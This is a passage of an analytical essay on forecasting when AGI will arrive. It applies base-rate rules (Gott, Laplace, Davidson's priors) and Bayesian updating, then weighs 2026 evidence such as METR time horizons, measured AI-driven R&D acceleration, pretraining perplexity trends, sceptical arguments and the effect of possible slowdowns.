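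### Why growth can't continue for long

Holden Karnofsky argues in *This Can't Go On* that this century is unusual whatever happens with AI. At 2 percent growth a year, the world economy doubles about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's.

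In a follow-up, *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, he considers the objection that people could keep improving the quality of life without using more materials. He grants that a civilisation might get that much value from each atom, but only after changes far more radical than any in history. He therefore expects growth to fade, explode until it reaches its limits, or end in collapse.

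Growth this fast can last for at most about 82 more centuries unless long periods of decline interrupt it. MacAskill accepts this and calls rapid growth the strongest argument against his own position, because people inventing things quickly are more likely to invent whatever matters most. But if the decisive event were certain to happen in one of those 82 centuries and equally likely in each, the chance would be 1.2 percent for this century and 0.12 percent for the next decade. Karnofsky's argument makes a dramatic century much less surprising, but it gives almost no reason to expect AGI by 2030 rather than 2130.

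### Seventy years without AGI

A forecast of AGI within ten years only requires that something happen soon for the first time, not that anyone be among the most influential people in history. There are simple rules for estimating the chance of such a first occurrence.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott thought of one such rule in 1969 while visiting the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, a critique by the physicist Carlton Caves, quotes his recollection that there was "nothing special about the timing of my visit". Gott published the idea in *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). The principle is named after Copernicus, who discovered that the Earth is not at the centre of the universe.

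Suppose that something has lasted *t* years and will last *T* years in total. If we see it at a random moment, *t*/*T* is equally likely to be any fraction between 0 and 1. It will last more than another *y* years only if *T* is greater than *t* + *y*, which means that *t*/*T* is less than *t*/(*t* + *y*). The chance of that is *t*/(*t* + *y*), so the chance that it ends within *y* years is

*y* / (*t* + *y*).

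In 1969 this rule gave the Berlin Wall a 20/28, or 71 percent, chance of falling within 20 years, and it fell in 1989. AI researchers have worked without producing AGI for 70 years, since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956. The rule gives a 10/80, or 12.5 percent, chance that this period ends within the next ten years, and even odds that it ends by 2096. Its 95 percent range runs from less than two more years to 2,730 more years.

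Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, reports several tests of his rule. Of 44 plays and musicals running in New York on the day his *Nature* paper appeared, 40 had closed, all within the 95 percent range. The rule also succeeded for 295 of 312 world leaders, or 94.55 percent. It was right about as often as he promised, but the top of each range is 1,521 times the bottom, so these results can't show that the rule is precise.

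Gott doesn't apply the rule at weddings, because guests have come to see a marriage begin. When Caves proposed testing it on 24 dogs, Gott replied that it should work for the whole group but not for the puppies alone. AGI raises a similar problem, because people mostly ask about its arrival after AI has done something impressive rather than at random moments. Gott also agrees that records of similar cases, where they exist, give narrower ranges, so his rule is most useful to someone who knows almost nothing else.

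The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had reached nearly the same formula from a different starting point. Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance *p* of producing AGI, and assume at the outset that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For a given *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the average of this over all values of *p* is 1/(*n* + 1). The chance of *n* + *m* failures is likewise 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second by the first shows that, after *n* failures, the next *m* trials will all fail with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The chance of at least one success is therefore

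*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1).

With 70 failures and ten years to go, this is 10/81, or about 12 percent.

### Changing the start date and the trial

In 1956, before any failures, Laplace's rule with yearly trials would have given AGI an absurdly high chance of arriving soon: 50 percent within a year and 91 percent within ten. The ten-year figure would have been 83 percent with two-year trials and 99 percent with monthly ones, although how we divide time has no effect on when AGI arrives. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) removes this dependence, and its version gives the same answer as Gott's for an event that has never happened.

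In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Tom Davidson (2021) addresses excessive optimism about AGI. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only annual updates on how many people and how much computing power AI research uses, and whether AGI exists.

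His method has four inputs: the chance of success on the first trial, the date when trials began, what counts as a trial, and how quickly failures should lower the initial estimate. If the first trial has a 1/*N* chance of success and the last input has his preferred setting, then after *n* failures the chance of success within *m* more trials is *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1). Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2.

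Davidson chooses *N* by looking at other hard problems. Eleven ambitious goals that scientists and engineers achieved took a median of 75 years, but a list of successes is a biased sample. Mathematicians have solved about one in 170 notable conjectures per year. Technologies that transform work and society are rarer still. His best guess for the first-year chance is 1/300, within a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, and he calls all the arguments for these numbers fairly weak.

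His formula gives the following chances of AGI within ten years from the end of 2026, with each calendar year as a trial.

| Chance in the first year | Trials began in 2000 | Trials began in 1956 | Trials began in 1650 | Trials began in 5000 BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 27% | 12% | 2.6% | 0.14% |
| 1/100 | 7.4% | 5.6% | 2.1% | 0.14% |
| 1/300 | 3.0% | 2.6% | 1.5% | 0.14% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.12% |

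Each start date has some rationale. Computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable around 2000. By 1650, philosophers were trying to represent rational thought in symbols. Someone might even choose 5000 BC, because people have always wanted to automate their work, but ancient years saw very little technological progress, so they shouldn't count as full trials. When Davidson weights years by progress, the whole period from 5000 BC to 1956 counts as only 139 modern years. With a first-year chance of 1/300, this weighting raises the last column's figure from 0.14 percent to 1.9 percent.

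The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. Research effort and computing power have grown quickly, so counting each 1 percent increase in either as a trial gives many more trials per decade than counting calendar years. In 2021, Davidson's central estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 were 4 percent with calendar years, 8 percent with researchers' total working years, and 15 percent with the computing power used to develop the largest AI system. His overall estimate was 8 percent, with a range from 1 to 18.

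On this approach, past failures are weak evidence against AGI arriving soon. If the chance of success in the first year was 1/300, 70 years of failure reduce the chance in the next year only to 1/370. People who give AGI almost no chance in the next ten years must therefore have other evidence, or have thought from the beginning that it would take many centuries.

### How far can evidence move the figure?

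Davidson's imaginary hermit has never seen an AI system, but a person who has seen one can update the hermit's prior with Bayes' rule, by converting it to odds and multiplying by the likelihood ratio. A 12 percent chance of AGI within ten years is odds of 12 to 88. If the evidence is ten times as likely when AGI arrives in that period as when it doesn't, the odds become 120 to 88, a probability of about 58 percent.

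| Starting probability | After a ratio of 3 | After a ratio of 10 | After a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 29% | 58% | 93% |
| 2.6% | 7% | 21% | 73% |
| 1 in 77,000 | 0.004% | 0.013% | 0.13% |

The ratio of 10 is only an illustration. Evidence that strong has to be something that people who expect AGI late would not have expected to see. Suppose AI that can complete months-long research projects unaided would exist by now in half of the worlds where AGI arrives by 2036, but in only 5 percent of the others. Seeing such AI would then justify a ratio of 10. A higher test score might be 95 percent likely in the first kind of world and 80 percent likely in the second, which gives a ratio of only 1.2. Ten such scores don't add up to strong evidence if one improvement in the models produced them all. Growth in computing power also shouldn't count twice, once in the prior and again as evidence.

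A forecaster's sincerity is almost no evidence that AGI is near, because honest people also make mistakes. Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky seem to have meant what they predicted in the 1950s and 1960s, when AGI was not near. If 95 percent of people who predict imminent AGI would be sincere when it was near and 90 percent when it wasn't, learning that a forecaster is sincere would raise a 12 percent probability that AGI is near to less than 13 percent. Forecasters' reasons may be strong evidence, which readers can judge by examining them.

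MacAskill's worry about faulty reasoning also limits how large the ratio can be. Suppose that in one of every 20 worlds where AGI is far away, people would still have made as persuasive a case for imminent AGI as today's. Then the ratio for today's case can't exceed 20, however overwhelming the case seems. A ratio of 20 would raise 12 percent to 73 percent, but one in 100 million only to one in 5 million. Human fallibility is therefore a very strong objection to the claim that we are among the most influential people ever, but a much weaker one to a forecast of AGI by 2036.

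"Why us?" is therefore a good reason to ask for evidence about AI, but not to ignore it. Before considering that evidence, a 1 to 12 percent chance of AGI within ten years is defensible, and the choice within that range depends mostly on how hard AGI seemed at the start. None of these rules can settle that choice or show how much AGI would matter. Someone who thinks AGI has a 58 percent chance of arriving within ten years, and a one in four chance of being the most important event in history if it does, should put the chance of both at about 15 percent.

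## What separates the present from earlier periods of high expectation?

Earlier optimists also had evidence. Herbert Simon could point to a program that proved theorems, and expert systems saved companies money in the 1980s. Today's evidence has to be better than theirs, not just more exciting, to raise a low prior by much.

| | 1956 to 1973 | Early 1980s | 2020s |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the best systems could do | Prove theorems, tell an O from an A, steer a robot down a straight corridor | Apply a specialist's rules to one task, such as configuring computer orders | Write software, solve famous open problems in mathematics, converse on almost any subject |
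| How people measured progress | By demonstrations, and by games such as chess | By the money a system saved its owner | By shared tests, task lengths and prediction error, tracked for years |
| How general the methods were | A separate program for each problem | A separate set of rules for each task | One model for many subjects |
| Money and use | Mostly government grants, with few users | A few million dollars in 1980, billions by 1988 | Over $100 billion in annualised revenue at two companies |
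| What optimists inferred | A machine that does what clever people do will soon do the rest | Mostly that narrow systems would spread | AI that speeds up AI research will soon take it over |

Some of the argument has hardly changed. Optimists still reason from what AI can do now to what it will soon do, and sceptics still make Hubert Dreyfus's objection that success on tidy problems is a poor guide to performance on messy ones. Commercial success is also weak evidence that AGI is close, since a profitable industry grew up around expert systems when AGI was nowhere near.

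Researchers can now measure how AI's abilities change over time. In 1965 nobody could graph this, so Dreyfus and the researchers he criticised mostly argued over anecdotes. The generality of AI systems is also new. Deep Blue could do almost nothing except play chess, while a single model can now write a program, translate a letter and explain a proof. AI also does some of the work of building better AI, a loop that I. J. Good described in the 1960s without a working example.

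### How long a task can AI do now?

In January 2026 the longest 50 percent time horizon that METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra predicted that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave a one in five chance that it would exceed about 40. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relying on a report in The Information, says that by November models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is about 40 hours, already the top of Cotra's range. Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, at which going from five hours to 40 takes about 11 months.

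METR's older tasks were too short to measure this, and METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. For the November update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks they estimate would take people far longer.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid METR's analysis allowing for error in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But an error in the completion times as large as the typical difference between two skilled people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

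A tenfold increase in time horizon is also easier to achieve at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. A model that could do the first could almost do the second, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the growth of earlier years was therefore easier to achieve. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, so the finding is no reason to dismiss the growth of 2026.

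A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks as long as its 50 percent horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. An employer who gave it a two-hour task wouldn't know in advance which of these groups it belonged to.

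### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The most important new evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

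The public part of the evidence is mostly a single index, which combines scores from many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Estimate | Speed relative to before |
|---|---|
| METR's main calculation | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent confidence interval for it | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
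| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The drop to 1.4 matters. METR couldn't tell whether Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or whether its models are less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. AI was mostly helping people rather than replacing them. It could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

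Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR admits that much of that evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations". Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. But METR took no payment, and it disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. The redactions make the estimate harder to rely on, but they aren't a sign that it is too high, since a company that wanted to look impressive would have had reason to publish the evidence.

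Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project used METR's estimate to work out how much AI alone speeds up progress. They put it at about 1.7 times, assuming that progress is 1.9 times as fast and that AI supplies 80 percent of the extra 0.9. They calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, which reaches the same speed-up around April 2027. In August they had judged the world to be somewhat behind the scenario overall. The new figure is uncertain, because METR would not be surprised by a true acceleration of 1.3 or 3 times, which would give 1.2 or 2.6 for AI alone.

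Few people expected this acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI.) Mowshowitz also concedes that someone looking only at released models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise the old pace. The faster trend depends on models that the public can't use.

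METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research in July. It agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

### A sharp fall in prediction error

OpenAI supplied a second kind of evidence on 22 November. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, argues that most of a language model's intelligence comes from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict the next piece of a very large body of text, before it learns to answer questions. The paper also publishes OpenAI's record of perplexity, which measures how uncertain those predictions are. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as unsure of what comes next as someone choosing among eight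 equally likely options.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the 13 models for METR. The test text was OpenAI's own code, held back from training. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year in the first period and 14 percent a year in the second. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction error to its size and training data, would have suggested a slowdown.

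The curve alone doesn't establish why it bent. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, offers a more mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model known as Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI may have fixed an old problem and used computing power that had built up in the meantime. This explanation fits the date of the bend and doesn't require AI systems to have helped with the research. But a company can catch up this way only once, so the explanation will look much weaker if perplexity is still falling as fast in late 2027.

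Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad indexes of AI capabilities show no matching break in their trends. In a short research note of 5 December, METR suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer written reasoning, so a model that predicts better need not improve its test scores by the same amount. METR calls this a hypothesis and says the note had less review than its usual reports.

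Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. That stage was behind an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures at about the time "reasoning" models appeared. The exception was a measure that allowed models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not focused on.

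METR's two analyses point in the same direction, but they cover different companies, stages of training and start dates. They are better evidence of rapid progress in 2026 than of a single process that will keep accelerating.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slower change in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. They later explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable, and Narayanan now stresses that they expect a transformation on the scale of the industrial revolution. They reject the idea of AI as a separate, superintelligent species. They expect it to change the economy as earlier technologies did, through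 a series of steps, with invention only the first.

Both sides could therefore be right, because AI could outperform top experts in a laboratory in 2028 and still take decades to change hospitals and law firms. Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine learning researchers, that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. The AI Futures Project predicts such a discontinuity for 2027, so the framework can't by itself count against that prediction.

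Narayanan also argues that recursive self-improvement is further away than it looks. He was replying to an Anthropic chart that showed AI taking over more and more of the company's research tasks. He wrote that handing a task to AI is not the same as automating it, and that several more gaps remain before an intelligence explosion: from tasks to whole processes, from processes to faster progress, and from faster progress to self-improvement. He gave software as a precedent. A year earlier, many people had thought that once AI wrote nearly all the code, output would explode and programmers would become obsolete. AI now writes nearly all the code on many teams. Narayanan observes that these teams release software somewhat faster but still need people, and that it is unclear whether users are better off.

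He adds that individual scientists have become more productive for decades, while science as a whole has slowed down by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone relies on similar models and has similar ideas. In the same chart, the share of tasks at the highest level of automation was still zero. He expects people to keep the essential but hard-to-specify work between tasks, even if AI does every task that someone can write down.

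METR's November estimate is evidence against one of these gaps. At Anthropic, automating more tasks seems to have led to faster progress, at least on tests. Narayanan could answer with his view that real progress becomes clear only in retrospect and that people who chase what they can measure may chase the wrong thing. That might be true of AI research, but it is less convincing after a year in which the resulting models also solved problems that mathematicians had cared about for decades.

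### Experiments, chips and hands

Researchers can think of ideas faster than they can test them. If a fifth of a project's time goes to experiments that nobody can shorten, even infinitely fast researchers would finish it only five times faster.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates in three steps what a doubling of progress would require when such limits exist. She works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic assessment.

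1. AI improves because companies use more computing power and because they find better algorithms. If each normally supplies half of the progress, and computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, in a standard economic formula called Cobb–Douglas, speeding up the search by some factor takes the square of that factor in labour. Two to three times therefore becomes four to nine.
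3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour still. Cotra settles on perhaps ten times, and calls this very uncertain.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's estimate. The agreement could easily be luck, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them and a different assumption in the second step would change Cotra's estimate a lot.

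The calculation supports both sides. If ten times as much labour only doubles progress, experiments are already a severe constraint, but progress still doubles. The calculation also uses a Cobb–Douglas function, in which more labour can always make up for a shortage of experiments, though less and less efficiently. If research needs some minimum amount of testing that labour can't replace, the acceleration would level off.

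*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Sceptics would like to check this finding above all, but they can't because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

Chips and power stations take years to build, but figures from Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, suggest that this slows AI progress less than many people assumed. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations in training, outside estimates of that number have typically been too high, and better algorithms have supplied most of the recent gains. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it for experiments as well as for training.

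Physical work is a stronger reason to expect some milestones late, since high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires machines to do every manual job, and AI is still far worse at physical tasks than at computer work. A superhuman AI researcher could arrive earlier because it wouldn't need physical skills, but robot plumbers would follow soon afterward only if automated researchers solved robotics quickly and factories could then build robots quickly.

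### Where is the growth in GDP?

AI has so far had no large effects on GDP or employment. A sceptic might take this as evidence that AI is not close to doing most valuable work, but most forecasters expected no large effects by now, including Benjamin Todd, who takes the possibility of AGI by 2030 seriously.

The lack of effects is therefore weak evidence about AGI. A company could automate its own researchers while most offices had changed little. AI is also still a small industry, since OpenAI and Anthropic's combined $100 billion in annualised revenue is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output. Customers may gain much more than they pay, but sales of that size could easily double without a noticeable change in GDP.

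This excuse won't last if sales keep growing. The leading companies' revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025. Two more years at that rate would turn $100 billion into about $2.5 trillion, or 2 percent of world output, and the effects should be obvious. Growth will probably slow well before then, which would make Narayanan and Kapoor's view more plausible, along with forecasts that separate the arrival of AGI from its use.

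### Tidy tasks and whole jobs

The best current argument for later dates is a modern version of Dreyfus's. METR gives three reasons why even a long time horizon doesn't mean that AI can do whole jobs. The people it timed had little background knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire, rather than an experienced employee, two hours. The tasks mostly involve software. They also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and vague goals. In follow-up work, METR found that AI's performance "drops substantially" when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

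For its November update, METR tried some tasks that require judgement. It asked models to design new AI tests for its researchers, who judged none of them useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor was not surprised, and welcomed the move towards open-ended tests. Companies train models with reinforcement learning, which works well when a computer can check the answer and badly when success is vague or takes months to confirm. A superhuman AI researcher would have to be good at choosing research directions, where success is vague.

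In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on the work that AI does inside the two companies. He measures the gap between the length of task it completes 80 percent of the time and the length that public trends imply. Naam does not habitually doubt new technology. The blog that published his *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) credits him with foreseeing the rise of solar power and batteries long before most people did.

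| Source of the expected task length | Times longer than at OpenAI | Times longer than at Google |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trend, extended using test scores | 33 | 41 |
| The original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |

A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take about 20 months at four months each. If AI's performance on real work were improving as fast as its performance on tests, the gap Naam describes would delay the automation of research by less than two years. He argues that performance on real work is improving much more slowly, because the task length at OpenAI grew far less between June and October than either trend predicted. If that continues, test results will become a worse and worse guide to real work, and forecasts of the 2030s or later will be much easier to defend.

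Four months is a short time over which to judge a trend. Naam's comparison also relies on converting scores on one index into time horizons, and the companies' figures depend on which tasks employees choose to give to AI. Even so, this is direct evidence on a question that short, tidy tests can't settle. Lifland and colleagues' forecast requires the gap to close during 2027 or to prove unimportant for AI research.

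### What forecasters expected from a threefold speed-up

Soon after the release of GPT-5 in 2025, a pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters about the chance of a threefold speed-up. The specialists put it at 20 percent and the superforecasters at 8 percent. METR now estimates a speed-up smaller than threefold.

The question concerned "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. A model trained with twice the computing power, using algorithms that need half as much computing power for the same result, has four times the effective compute. Progress would count as three times faster if effective compute grew as much in any two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. METR's estimate for Anthropic can't settle the question because it uses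 test scores at only one company.

The two groups largely agreed on what would change their minds. When they assumed that AI could beat human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' estimate rose from 8 to 18 percent, while the specialists' estimate hardly changed. They would have learned little from AI beating people at day-long research problems, since many of them already expected that by 2027.

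The specialists and superforecasters disagreed far more about the consequences. The survey asked about four extreme events, including the world's energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID. For every event, the specialists' median estimate was above 18 percent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. Both groups raised their estimates when told to assume a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. The specialists generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. Superforecasters were split on that, and they doubted that even AGI would change energy use so fast, because of physical limits and human intervention.

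The medians are rough, because there were 18 participants and their answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude. But they show how someone could accept METR's estimate in full and still expect the next few years to look fairly ordinary outside the AI companies.

### How much would a slowdown move the dates?

The earliest forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. How far a slowdown would shift them depends on its form.

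Dario Amodei has proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If three such models came before a superhuman AI researcher, the waits would add six to nine months, moving a predicted arrival date of September 2027 to between March and June 2028. Companies that did other useful research during the waits would lose less time.

A ban on using AI for AI research would slow progress more. If AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast, work that would take ten months at today's pace would take 17 months without AI. The actual delay would be longer, because the ban would also prevent any further acceleration.

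Pachocki's proposal sets no fixed length for a pause. Companies would agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, and would cross each one only after reaching some milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. The date of AGI would then depend on the speed of safety research, which nobody has forecast nearly as carefully as AGI itself. If companies kept buying chips and improving other software during a pause, they would make up some of the lost time afterwards.

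An overall forecast has to include the chance of a slowdown. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027 if nobody intervenes, and a 30 percent chance of a slowdown long enough to rule that out. The overall chance is 70 percent of 60 percent, or 42 percent. The forecaster can therefore say that such a system will probably arrive in 2027 if there is no slowdown, but still think that it probably won't arrive that year.
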